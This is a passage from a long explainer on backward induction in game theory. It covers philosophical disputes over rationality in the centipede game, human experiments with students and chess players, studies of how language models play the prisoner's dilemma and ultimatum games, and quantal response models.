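Stalnaker instead asks what Player 2 would believe if he had to move. Player 1's decision to continue would surprise him, and he might doubt that she would choose sensibly at decision 3. He would no longer know that continuing was better, so he could rationally stop. Player 1 knows he would react this way, so she is right to take 2 now instead of getting 1. Both players are rational at every decision point, both know it, and the game still ends at (2, 2).

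Halpern expressed the difference between Aumann's and Stalnaker's accounts by adding a function *f* that takes a state *ω* and a decision point *x* and returns the state most like *ω* in which play does reach *x*. Aumann tests whether a player is rational at *x* by what she knows in *ω*, while Stalnaker uses what she knows in *f*(*ω*, *x*), where her beliefs may differ. Stalnaker (1998) concludes in *Belief revision in games* that whether a choice is rational depends on both a player's beliefs and her policy for revising them after a surprise.

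### Defending the prediction for the centipede

Aumann considers the critics' argument unsound, but he also found a way to avoid it for the centipede game. In *On the Centipede Game* (1998), he requires players to choose rationally only at the decisions that play actually reaches, a condition he calls material rationality. This condition does not restrict what players would do at other decisions.

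Among all the states in which material rationality is common knowledge, there is a latest decision that play reaches. If that were decision 4, everyone would know that play never gets past it. At decision 3, Player 1 would therefore know that Player 2 would stop if she continued, which would give her 2. She would get 3 by stopping, so she would stop, and play would not reach decision 4, which contradicts the assumption. The same contradiction arises for every decision except the first, so Player 1 must stop at once.

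This argument depends on when we judge what a player knows. Aumann gives an example that corresponds to our centipede game if it ends after decision 3, with payoffs of (2, 4) if Player 1 continues there. There are three possible states:

| State | Player 1 | Player 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Continues at decision 1, stops at decision 3 | Continues | (3, 1) |
| B | Stops at decision 1, would continue at decision 3 | Would continue | (1, 0) |
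| C | Stops at decision 1, would continue at decision 3 | Would stop | (1, 0) |

At the start, Player 1 can't tell B from C, and Player 2 can't tell A from B. In state A, stopping at decision 2 would give Player 2 a payoff of 2 instead of 1, but in state B, continuing would give him 4. Since he can't tell these states apart at the start, he doesn't yet know that stopping is better. If we judged him by that knowledge, he would count as rational in state A, and the game would not end at once. But when his turn comes, he has seen Player 1 continue, so he knows that the state is A and that she will stop at decision 3. Aumann therefore judges players by what they know when they choose.

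Material rationality isn't enough to make the prediction hold in every game. In the game that ends at (3, 3) if everyone continues, Player 1 can stop at decision 1 because she knows that Player 2 would stop at decision 2. Play then never reaches decision 2, so nobody violates material rationality.

Philosophers have defended the prediction with similar arguments. Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Grappling With the Centipede* (1998) accepts that the usual argument unreasonably requires players to expect rational choices at every point and to keep expecting them after any amount of irrational play. It still defends backward induction for games like the centipede, in which the predicted move always ends the game. *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (Broome and Rabinowicz, 1999) also concludes that the argument is valid for the centipede and that the game ends at the first move.

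These defences are strongest if the players have knowledge, which in Aumann's model, unlike ordinary belief, is never false. If Player 2 knows that Player 1 will stop, she will stop, and he never faces a surprise. Suppose instead that Player 2 only believes that Player 1 will stop, and would take her for a habitual continuer if she didn't. She is aware of this, so she continues, he continues too, and she stops at decision 3 with a payoff of 3. Both chose rationally given their beliefs, and each believed at the start that the other was rational. *Belief Revision in Games of Perfect Information* (2004) confirms that common belief in rationality before the game doesn't imply backward induction, even if the belief is true. A further condition is needed on what players believe after revising their beliefs.

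### Disagreements about logic and disagreements about rationality

Little of this dispute is still about logic. Aumann's and Stalnaker's theorems each follow from the definitions they start with. Even Bicchieri's charge of inconsistency doesn't contradict Apt and Simon's example in which rationality is common knowledge. In that example, the players have this knowledge at the start and nobody departs from the prediction. Bicchieri asks what players could know at a point reached only if someone has departed from it.

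The remaining disagreement is about what we should call rational. Under Aumann's 1995 definition, Player 2 is irrational if he would make a foolish choice even at a point he knows play won't reach. Critics think it is often unreasonable to keep treating Player 1 as rational after she does something a rational player wouldn't do. No theorem can show them to be wrong, because mathematics doesn't determine what a surprising move is evidence of.

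Binmore (1997), in *Rationality and backward induction*, criticises the formal arguments on both sides because they leave out the context that determines how we should understand "if she had continued". A slip is a good explanation for Player 1 continuing if she chooses by pressing one of two buttons that are close together, but a poor one if she has just continued for the tenth time in a long game. Binmore later softened his opposition to Aumann. *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012) argues that Aumann's claim is justified if we interpret "knowledge" suitably.

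### Two ways to explain a surprise

Other theorists make an explicit assumption about how players interpret unexpected moves. Andrés Perea, for example, has studied common belief in future rationality. Under this assumption, each player always believes that the others will choose rationally from now on, whatever they have done so far, and that the others think the same way. In the centipede game, Player 2 therefore ignores Player 1's first move when predicting her next one, and he stops.

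Battigalli (2026), in *Backward Induction and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, describes continuation rationalizability, which assumes that players attribute every unexpected move to a mistake in carrying out a plan and expect no further mistakes. In finite games with perfect information and no relevant ties, this leads to exactly the backward-induction strategies, including the moves at points that play never reaches. But Battigalli finds the assumption questionable. He suspects that backward induction seems compelling because it resembles how one person plans ahead. A person can predict her own later choices because she knows how she would think in each situation, but she can't know this about other people.

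Under strong rationalizability, by contrast, a player keeps looking for a rational explanation of what the others have done and gives up only if there is none. *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games* (Battigalli, 1997) shows that this amounts to all players sharing the same ranked list of hypotheses. Each player assumes the others reason in the most sophisticated way compatible with their moves so far, and switches to the next hypothesis when they do something the current one rules out.

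The two principles can lead to different plans, as in this game from Battigalli's 2026 lecture:

```
   1        2        3        4
  P1 ----> P2 ----> P1 ----> P2 ----> (4, 0)
   |        |        |        |
(3, 0)   (0, 1)   (1, 0)   (0, 2)
```

By backward induction, both players would stop at every decision. But if Player 1 continues at decision 1, Player 2 can infer her plan by forward induction. Her only payoff above the 3 she gave up is 4, and she can get it only by continuing at decision 3 as well, so if she is rational, she must be planning to do that. Player 2 should therefore continue at decision 2 and stop at decision 4, which gives him 2 instead of 1. Player 1 foresees that she would never get the 4, so she stops at once and takes 3.

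The game ends in the same place under both principles, although Player 2's plan is different. In every finite game with perfect information and no relevant ties, strong rationalizability leads to the same end point as backward induction. We can therefore use backward recursion to predict the outcome without assuming that players ignore the past, but we need that assumption if we use it to predict how a player would respond to a surprise.

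In the six-move centipede game, the charitable reading of Player 1's first move even supports Player 2's plan to stop. The most sophisticated explanation of that move is that she expects him to continue once and intends to stop at decision 3. If she does, he gets 2 by stopping and only 1 by continuing.

### Letting the past change the prediction

Seven goes further and proposes a new solution concept, historical equilibrium, in which inference from past moves can change the outcome as well as the plans. One example is a centipede game with three decisions:

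```
   1        2        3
  P1 ----> P2 ----> P1 ----> (3, 5)
   |        |        |
   2     (0, 3)   (4, 1)
```

Under backward induction, Player 1 stops at decision 1 and gets a payoff of 2. In a historical equilibrium, each player chooses a baseline probability of continuing at each of their own decisions, and also a number between 1 and 2. The product of the two players' numbers, *K*, increases the weight on the case in which Player 2 continues at decision 2 and Player 1 continues at decision 3. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1.

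Besides immediate stopping, this game has one equilibrium in which Player 1 continues. The baseline probabilities are 2/3 for Player 2 at decision 2 and 1/5 for Player 1 at decision 3, and *K* is 4. Once Player 1 has continued at decision 1, the probabilities are:

| | Player 1 would stop at decision 3 | Player 1 would continue at decision 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 2 stops at decision 2** | 4/21 | 1/21 |
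| **Player 2 continues at decision 2** | 8/21 | 8/21 |

If Player 2 continues, the chance that Player 1 will continue at decision 3 is 1/2, above the baseline of 1/5. On average, Player 1 gets 8/3, which is more than the 2 she could take at the start, and Player 2 gets 3.

Planning to stop at decision 3, where she would get 4 instead of 3, would not raise her average payoff, because in Seven's model a change in her plan also changes how Player 2 behaves. If she planned to stop for certain, the chance that he continues would fall from 16/21 to 2/3. Her average payoff would then be 4 × 2/3 = 8/3, the same as before.

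The weak point of historical equilibrium is that Player 1 can't reconsider her plan when she reaches decision 3. Player 2 has already moved by then, so Player 1 could take the 4 without losing anything, but historical equilibrium evaluates whole plans from the start of the game. Someone who thinks a rational player always takes the better of two available payoffs will reject historical equilibrium.

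Continuing isn't always an equilibrium. Seven changes the payoffs to 100 for Player 1 if she stops at once, and to (0, 100), (200, 10) and (40, 250) for the later outcomes. Player 1 would give up 160 by continuing at decision 3. A historical equilibrium with continuation requires 40*K* to exceed 200, but *K* is at most 4, so she stops at once. She also stops at once in centipede games where the two payoffs always have the same total and backward induction strictly favours stopping at every decision.

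### Influencing a player who assumes nothing

A player might also refuse to assume that the others are rational. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) studies a Player 1 who judges each move only by the worst payoff that could follow it. Player 2 knows this and may reveal some of his future moves before play begins. Whatever he reveals must be true, and he must keep to it.

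In their simplest example, Player 1 goes left or right, and Player 2 then chooses between two end points. Player 1 gets 0 or 2 if she goes left and 1 or 3 if she goes right. Her worst payoff is higher on the right, so she goes right. Player 2 then prefers the end point with payoffs (3, 2), so she gets 3 and he gets 2.

Now suppose Player 2 reveals that if Player 1 goes left, he would choose the end point with payoffs (2, 3). Going left now guarantees her 2, while going right still guarantees only 1, so she goes left. His payoff rises from 2 to 3 and hers falls from 3 to 2, even though he told her the truth.

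Player 1 could have worked out what Player 2 told her from his payoffs. Using backward induction, she would have predicted that his choices lead to (2, 3) on the left and (3, 2) on the right, and gone right. He gains by telling her only one of these choices. If he revealed both, she would still go right.

The same method works in longer games. If each player has *n* turns with two moves at each, Player 2 needs at most *n* disclosures to bring about any outcome he can induce this way. With ten turns each, the tree has 1,048,576 end points, but ten disclosures are enough.

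But he can't induce every outcome. Suppose each player has two turns, and Player 1's payoffs at the 16 end points run from 0 on the far left to 15 on the far right. She always goes right at both of her turns, because the lowest payoff there is higher than any on the left. Player 2 can therefore bring about only the end points that give her 10, 11, 14 or 15. Finding his best option may also be hard in a long game, because the number of paths he might have to check grows exponentially with the number of turns.

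## Whether people and language models reason backward: the experiments

In experiments, people often depart from what backward induction predicts, for at least three possible reasons. They may not look far enough ahead. They may look ahead but doubt that the other players will. Or they may care about what the others get, so the payoffs shown in the game tree are not their real payoffs. Results from a single game are rarely enough to tell these explanations apart, so experimenters have changed the games to rule some of them out.

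### Students and the centipede game

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, had students play for two pots of money. On each turn, a player either takes the larger pot and leaves the smaller one to the other player, or passes, which doubles both pots. In the shortest version, the pots start at 40 cents and 10 cents. If the players pass on all four turns, the first player gets $6.40 and the second gets $1.60. By backward induction, the first player should take the 40 cents on the first turn.

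The 138 participants rarely ended a game at the first decision. *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) reports that only 37 of the 662 games ended there and that 23 reached the last decision. According to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*, the first player took the money immediately in 7 percent of the four-move games, 1 percent of the six-move games and 15 percent of the games with higher payoffs. Passing could pay well, and *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (Engineering & Science, 1994) describes one participant who went home with $75 after less than an hour. Someone who took 40 cents in each of ten games would have left with $7, including $3 for showing up.

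All three explanations fit these results. A player who doesn't look ahead may pass because the pots are growing, and so may a player who cares about both people's earnings. A selfish player who looks ahead may also pass if she doubts that the second player will take. With these payoffs a little doubt is enough, since passing earns her more on average if the chance that he passes too is above 1/7.

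McKelvey and Palfrey based their own explanation on such doubts. If a few players are altruists who always pass, selfish players gain by imitating them early on and taking later. A model with about 5 percent altruists and some random error fitted the data well.

Together with Mark Fey, they then tested this explanation in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* (1996). The two pots now started equal, and each pass moved a quarter of the smaller pot into the larger one, so passing no longer increased the total. With pots of $1 each, the first player could take $1 at once. If she passed, the second player could take $1.25 and leave her 75 cents. Selfish players therefore had a reason to take immediately, and so did players who wanted equal shares, because taking at once gave the fairest split.

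Even so, more than half of the games went past the first move. Altruism can't easily explain this, since passing doesn't add any money to share. The remaining explanations are that players failed to look ahead or believed the other player would fail to. That belief has to be stronger than in the game with growing pots, because passing is now profitable only if the other player's chance of passing too is above 4/11. Players did take much sooner than in that game, and all the games ended early.

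Iriberri and colleagues designed 16 centipede games, each with six decisions. The total grew in some games and stayed the same, shrank, or went up and down in others, so each explanation predicted different choices. Participants wrote down a plan for each game and learned nothing about anyone else's choices until the end, so they couldn't adjust to one another.

Only about 10 percent of the participants planned to take at the first decision in most of the games. Most of the rest behaved in one of two ways. Some seemed to make mistakes, but fewer when mistakes were costly, and others seemed to assume that their opponents thought fewer steps ahead than they themselves did. Concern for the other player's payoff explained very little. A 2017 study by P.J. Healy found support for that explanation, but it used only games in which the players' total payoff grows, where altruism can produce the largest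 gains.

Asking people for complete plans can change what they choose. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compare six centipede games under three ways of collecting choices to find out when and why this happens. Iriberri and colleagues compared their participants' plans with choices in the first games of earlier experiments and found no difference.

People also change their play with practice. In McKelvey and Palfrey's sessions, later games tended to end sooner, as players who had lost a pot learned to take earlier. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) also found that play moved towards the equilibrium as participants played ten rounds against changing opponents.

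### Two studies of chess players that disagree

Chess players are used to working out an opponent's replies, and they know that other chess players are too. If people pass because they can't look ahead, or because they doubt that their opponent can, two chess players should stop early.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, tested this at chess tournaments. The pots started at $4 and $1 and again doubled with each pass, up to $256 and $64 after six passes. Of the chess players who moved first, 69 percent stopped at once. *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020) reanalyses the data from these 211 games and shows that all 26 grandmasters stopped at once, as did 22 of the 29 International Masters, the next title down. Only 7.5 percent of students stopped at once.

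Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011), in *Checkmate*, repeated the experiment with 206 players at two American tournaments, using the same payoffs and following the original procedure closely. They got almost the opposite result:

| | Palacios-Huerta and Volij | Levitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 211 | 102 |
| Ended at the first decision | 69% | 3.9% |
| Grandmasters who stopped at once | 26 of 26 | 0 of 16 |

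One obvious difference in procedure is that Levitt and colleagues had each pair play two other games as well. But the players didn't know this in advance, and among the pairs who began with the centipede game, even fewer (1.9 percent) stopped at once. Differences in chess skill can't explain the gap either, since grandmasters took part in both studies.

The two groups of chess players may have played differently because they expected different things of their opponents. In the American study, only about one in ten games ended at the second decision, and first movers who passed earned $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they would have earned by stopping. If nearly every second mover had been ready to stop, passing would usually have earned them $2. Each way of playing therefore makes sense for someone who expects the others to play that way, but this doesn't explain why the two groups'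 expectations would differ so much.

A laboratory experiment by Palacios-Huerta and Volij supports the idea that expectations matter. They had students and chess players play ten games each, and varied who faced whom. According to the working paper, also called *Field Centipedes*, games ended at the first decision ten times as often when students faced chess players as when they faced other students. Chess players stopped at the first decision less often against students than against each other. Their ability to look ahead was the same in both cases, so they were probably responding to what they expected of the opponent.

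In the American games, 37 percent of the players who reached the sixth and last decision passed. By passing, they gave up $64 for certain and raised the other player's payoff from $32 to $256. Doubt about the opponent can't explain this choice, because no one moves afterwards. Some of these players may have been confused, but generosity is a natural explanation. Levitt and colleagues point out that tournament players often cooperate, for example by agreeing in advance to share prize money. One grandmaster who played to the end described the opponent as a friend who could be trusted.

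### Games with a single winner

Concern for others matters much less when one player wins everything. Levitt and colleagues therefore had the same chess players race to 100. The players took turns adding a number to a running total, and whoever reached exactly 100 won $10. In one version they could add 1 to 10, as in the game between Alice and Bob we solved earlier. In the other they could add 1 to 9, so the second player could always bring the total to the next multiple of ten. The winning strategy works against any opponent, so doubts about the opponent don't matter either.

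| | Adding 1 to 9 | Adding 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Totals to aim for | 10, 20, 30, …, 90 | 1, 12, 23, …, 89 |
| A player reached the first of these and made no mistake afterwards | 57.3% of games | 12.6% of games |
| The same, by the second of these totals | about two-thirds | about 20% |

Many chess players can evidently solve a ten-step problem, but a small change in the rules makes it much harder. Levitt and colleagues suggest that multiples of ten are easier to notice. A player who spots that pattern doesn't need to work back from 100, so the 57.3 percent figure may overstate how many reasoned backward. The race also requires less than full backward induction, because players can work out their own targets without finding the opponent's best move.

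The point at which players solved the game roughly shows how far ahead they looked. In the version with 1 to 10, about three-quarters of those who could still take control at 89 did so. One step further back, at 78, only about one in five did. The figures for the other version were almost the same, with nearly three-quarters at 90 and 24 percent at 80.

Practice helped in only one direction, from the easier race to the harder one. Players who had already played the 1-to-9 version solved the harder one by the time the count reached 12 nearly 30 percent of the time, about twice as often as those who hadn't. Levitt and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gneezy, Rustichini and Vostroknutov in which people playing shorter races switched from forward to backward reasoning as they gained experience.

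The same people played both kinds of game, so Levitt and colleagues could check whether the best backward reasoners stopped early in the centipede game. Fifteen players made no mistakes in either race. They had ten chances to stop at the first decision of the centipede game and never did. Across all their decisions there, they stopped 17 percent of the time, about as often as players who had solved neither race before its final stage. These fifteen players didn't pass because they were unable to reason backward.

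People still make mistakes when the prizes are much larger. In the American game show *The Price Is Right*, contestants take turns spinning a wheel and deciding whether to spin again, and whoever gets closest to a dollar without going over wins. Backward induction gives the best strategy, as in Cayley's lottery. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 40 years of these contests and found that contestants sometimes failed to follow that strategy.

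Most of these games were unfamiliar to the people playing them. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied first impressions directly, with more than 1,000 participants and 121 variations on tic-tac-toe. The games differed in their boards and in how many pieces made a row, and in some of them completing a row lost the game. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules and, without playing, estimated how likely the first player was to win.

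Collins and colleagues compared these estimates with those of several computer models. Their own model imagines about six complete games. At each turn it looks only one move ahead, prefers moves that help its own side or block the other, and leaves some room for chance. The table shows how much of the variation in people's estimates each model explained:

| Model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
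| One move ahead, with some chance | 81% |
| About five moves ahead, with better position estimates | 65% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 60% |
| Random moves | 47% |

Because people's answers varied, no model could have been expected to explain much more than 82 percent. People's estimates still generally favoured the right side in the 78 games for which Collins and colleagues could calculate the value under perfect play. The one-move model also predicted fairly well which moves beginners made. Its good fit suggests that people begin with a few quick forward simulations, and that backward reasoning takes extra effort or training. But the fit doesn't prove that people think the way the model does, and experts in one game may search deeper.

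### Recording what bargainers look at

The experiments so far infer people's reasoning from their choices. *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment that also recorded what people looked at before choosing. Two players bargained for up to three rounds over a shrinking sum. *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses* (Camerer and Johnson, 1993) describes a game of this kind, with $5.00 to divide in the first round, $2.50 in the second and $1.25 in the third.

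The players take turns making offers, as in the bargaining game solved earlier, and working back from the third round shows that Player 1 should open by offering $1.25 and keep $3.75. To find this offer, a player needs to know how much there is to divide in the later rounds. A computer display recorded which amounts participants looked at, in what order and for how long. Untrained participants didn't look at the amounts in the order backward induction requires, or for long enough, which suggested that they thought only a little way ahead.

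Some participants bargained with a program instead of a person, and knew that it would play the equilibrium strategy. They had no reason to be fair to it or to doubt its reasoning. *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* gives the average offers:

| Situation | Average offer |
|---|---|
| Bargaining with another person | $2.11 |
| Bargaining with the program | $1.84 |
| Bargaining with the program, after instruction in backward induction | $1.22 |
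| Predicted by backward induction | $1.25 |

Replacing the person with a program lowered the offer by 27 cents, and teaching people to look ahead lowered it by another 62 cents, about 70 percent of the total fall. The first 27 cents reflects fairness, doubt about the other player, or both. People may also have guessed from the instructions what the experimenters wanted to see, but the record of what people looked at also supports the conclusion that looking ahead accounts for most of the fall.

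When participants trained in the method bargained with untrained ones, offers settled about halfway between $2.11 and the equilibrium offer of $1.25. A trained player has good reason to offer more than $1.25 to someone who might reject it without working out what would happen next.

### Ultimatum offers and rejections

The ultimatum game needs only one step of backward reasoning, because the responder's decision ends it. If both players care only about money, the proposer should offer almost nothing. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) summarises experiments in which proposers offer about 40 percent of the money on average and responders often reject offers below 20 percent.

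Responders who turn down money must care about something besides their own earnings, such as fairness or punishing a greedy proposer. Nobody moves after them, so they can't be failing to look ahead or doubting a later player.

A generous offer is harder to interpret, because the proposer may be fair-minded or may be selfish and correctly expect responders to reject low offers often. If responders always accept offers of 40 percent of the money but accept 10 percent only half the time, a selfish proposer earns 60 percent by offering 40 and an average of 45 percent by offering 10. She reaches the generous offer by backward induction, predicting the responder's choice from his real preferences instead of assuming that he cares only about money.

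In the dictator game, the second player has to accept whatever the first gives, so the first player doesn't have to worry about rejection. People give less in this game than they offer in the ultimatum game, so ultimatum offers reflect partly generosity and partly a prediction about the responder.

Higher stakes bring people closer to the selfish prediction. In a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues with 916 participants in northeast India, the sum to be split ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours' wages. As the stakes rose, proposers offered a smaller share and responders rejected low offers less often. This makes sense if responders weigh fairness against money, because rejecting the same share costs more when the sum is larger.

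### Language models in the last round

Researchers have recently given these games to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, collecting 826,990 decisions. One game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The instructions stated the number of rounds, and the models saw everything that had happened so far. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0.

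Backward induction predicts defection in every round. The models behaved in very different ways:

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Up to round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | Declining | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | Above 54% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 2.7% | Below 2.7% | Below 2.7% |

For comparison, Affonso puts people's cooperation in the last round of such games at 10 to 20 percent.

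Defecting in the last round requires no recursion, so the models' last-round choices don't establish that Gemini 3 Pro reasons backward and Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't. Defecting then earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. A player only has to notice that the opponent can't retaliate afterward. The recursion starts with round 9, where a player has to conclude that cooperating is pointless because both will defect in round 10 anyway.

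Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half the time in round 9, so its play didn't unravel from the end. That doesn't show a failure to look ahead, though. In Affonso's study, the models played against each other and against fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here is what a player earns against tit-for-tat over ten rounds:

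| Player's choices | Total |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 |
| Cooperate until round 9, then defect | 32 |
| Cooperate until round 8, then defect twice | 30 |
| Always defect | 14 |

A player who reasoned backward and knew the opponent was playing tit-for-tat would cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. Late defection is therefore consistent with perfect backward reasoning about an opponent who isn't using backward induction.

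GPT-5 Nano's play comes closest to the prediction, but a player who treats each round as a separate game would play the same way, and Affonso describes its play this way. We could distinguish the two explanations by changing the length of the game. A player who cooperates when the end is far away but starts to defect several rounds before a known last round is responding to how many rounds remain, whereas a player who treats each round separately defects equally often however many remain.

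Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation in round 10 is ambiguous too. The stated payoffs favour defection, but the model may have had other aims, such as fairness. Its written reasoning referred to fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. Affonso considers this explanation plausible but can't rule out that the model wasn't inclined to use backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, varied what the models knew about the length of the game. The study used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Simulated players in groups of four each received 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and decided how many to put into a common fund. Every token in the fund paid 0.4 to each member, so contributing one cost its owner 0.6 but raised the group's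 total by 0.6.

People typically start by contributing about half of their tokens and then give less and less. The Qwen models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, so the description of the game's length did affect them. But their contributions did not drop in the last round, even when the instructions made clear which round was last.

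Teo concludes that the models recall how players usually behave in a type of game and don't calculate from the rounds that remain. The results fit this account, although a strong tendency to cooperate could also keep cooperation from dropping in the last round. Teo also writes that Affonso's models switched to defecting in the last round, but only some did, as the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show.

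Developers have released newer models since these experiments, and results from earlier versions do not reliably predict how later ones will behave. In Affonso's study, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 percent in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent in Gemini 3.

### Language models in the ultimatum game

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six language models to propose how to divide sums from $10 to $10,000, repeating each version of the question 50 times. Average offers ranged from 7.5 percent of the sum for GPT-5 mini to 67.9 percent for the small model Llama 3.2. Offers above half are hard to explain as protection against rejection, since a responder who wants a fair share should already accept half.

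The offers also depended heavily on who was playing. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that the larger Llama model, with $10 to divide, offered about 92 percent when it acted for itself against another AI, but 20 percent when it advised a person facing an AI. The game tree and the amounts of money are the same in both cases. A model might reasonably give more weight to a client's earnings than to its own, so the difference is better evidence of its aims than of its ability to look ahead.

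Polachek and colleagues came closer to separating generosity from the effect of possible rejection by comparing ultimatum offers with gifts in the dictator game. They had ten models divide sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees, 150 times in each situation. However generous a model is, the risk of rejection is a reason to offer more in the ultimatum game, not less.

Five models offered more when the other player could reject the offer: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the highest stakes), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five, including GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game, where the other player can't reject. This suggests that they weren't taking the threat of rejection into account. GPT-3.5 Turbo is older and generally weaker than GPT-4, so doing well on this comparison doesn't simply reflect general ability.

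DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, gave almost nothing in the dictator game. In the ultimatum game its most common offer was a single rupee, though it often offered more. In its written reasoning, it considered how little it could offer without being rejected, which is one step of backward induction. The answer depends on what the model assumes about the responder. Someone who cares only about money would accept one rupee, but most people would probably reject it.

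## Choosing a best move against later players who make mistakes

Backward recursion needs a prediction of what each later player will do, but it doesn't have to assume that they choose perfectly. If Player 1 thinks a later player sometimes makes mistakes, she can assign a probability to each of his possible moves and choose the move that gives her the highest average payoff.

### Probabilities in place of perfect choices

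We treat the other players' decisions as chance moves but still take the maximum when Player 1 moves. If another player moves at *x*, then *v*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*y*) *v*(*y*), where *q*(*y*) is the probability that they move to *y*.

The three-player game ends at (2, 5, 7) if everyone chooses perfectly. Now suppose Player 3 never errs, but Player 2 picks the worse of his two moves with probability *e*.

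- If Player 1 opens with L, the correct reply gives her 1 and a mistake gives her 7. Her average is (1 − *e*) × 1 + *e* × 7 = 1 + 6*e*.
- If she opens with R, the correct reply gives her 2 and a mistake gives her 4. Her average is 2 + 2*e*.

L is better when 1 + 6*e* is more than 2 + 2*e*, which is true when *e* is above 1/4. A mistake after either move would help her, but one after L would help much more.

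She doesn't need to know *e* exactly. If she thinks it is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6, she can use the average, 0.3, and open with L.

### Mistakes that depend on their cost

Player 2 may make mistakes more often after one opening than after the other. A mistake lowers his payoff by only 1 after L, from 4 to 3, but by 5 after R, from 5 to 0.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, proposed a model in which players choose better moves more often, but not always, and expect the others to do the same. In its most common form, the logit form, player *i* moves from *x* to *y* with probability

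*q*(*y*) = exp(*λvᵢ*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*λvᵢ*(*z*)),

where exp is the exponential function and *z* runs over all the points one move after *x*. The number *λ* measures the player's precision. At *λ* = 0 every move is equally likely, and as *λ* grows the player almost always picks the best one. With two moves, the chance of a mistake is 1/(1 + exp(*λc*)), where *c* is what the mistake costs.

We still solve the game from the end, because the last player's probabilities depend only on the payoffs, and they give the averages that the player before compares. If Player 3 remains perfect, Player 1's prospects are:

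| *λ* | Player 2 errs after L | Player 2 errs after R | Player 1 expects from L | Player 1 expects from R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 8% | 3.27 | 2.15 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.7% | 2.61 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 12% | less than 0.01% | 1.72 | 2.00 |

L is better when *λ* is below about 1.6. At that precision, Player 2 errs about one time in six after L and almost never after R. If Player 3 also errs, with the same *λ*, the limit rises to about 1.7, because Player 2 then loses less by erring after L and does so more often.

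The logit rule also predicts what an indifferent player will do. In Littman and colleagues' game, Player 1 can stop and get 4, or pass and let Player 2 choose whether she gets 3 or 100. Player 2 is indifferent, so under the logit rule he chooses each with probability 1/2 at any *λ*. Passing therefore gives Player 1 an average of 51.5, and she should pass. As *λ* grows without limit, the players' choices approach a sequential equilibrium, and McKelvey and Palfrey show that in nearly all games the logit rule selects a single one. Hidden moves are easier to handle than usual because every move has some chance of being played, so Bayes' rule determines the players' beliefs at every point in the game.

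Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, apply a variant to the four-move centipede game that starts with pots of 40 and 10 cents. Doubling all the payoffs in the logit formula has the same effect as doubling *λ*, so mistakes should become rare as the pots grow. But a quarter of the players who reached the last decision still passed. Goeree and colleagues therefore make each move's probability proportional to its expected payoff raised to the power *λ*, so that only the ratio of the payoffs matters. With *λ* = 1.16, the recursion gives:

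| Decision | Who chooses | Cents from taking | Average cents from passing | Predicted to take | Took in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | Player 2 | 320 | 160 | 69% | 75% |
| Third | Player 1 | 160 | 253 | 37% | 64% |
| Second | Player 2 | 80 | 185 | 27% | 38% |
| First | Player 1 | 40 | 164 | 16% | 7% |

The model reproduces the rise in taking towards the end without the altruists that McKelvey and Palfrey assumed in 1992. It fits poorly at the third decision, where most players took even though passing paid more on average.

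These averages assume that Player 1 might also make mistakes later. If she can trust herself to follow a plan, her best plan against the Player 2s in the experiment is to pass twice. She then earns $0.20 with probability 0.38 and an average of $2.20 otherwise, for an overall average of $1.44. If she takes at once, which is the backward induction solution, she earns $0.40.

More precise players can behave less like the backward-induction solution. As precision, *λ*, rises from zero, players initially take less often at the first three decisions because they notice that passing earns more against opponents who still err often. They start taking more often only when *λ* is high enough to make later mistakes rare.

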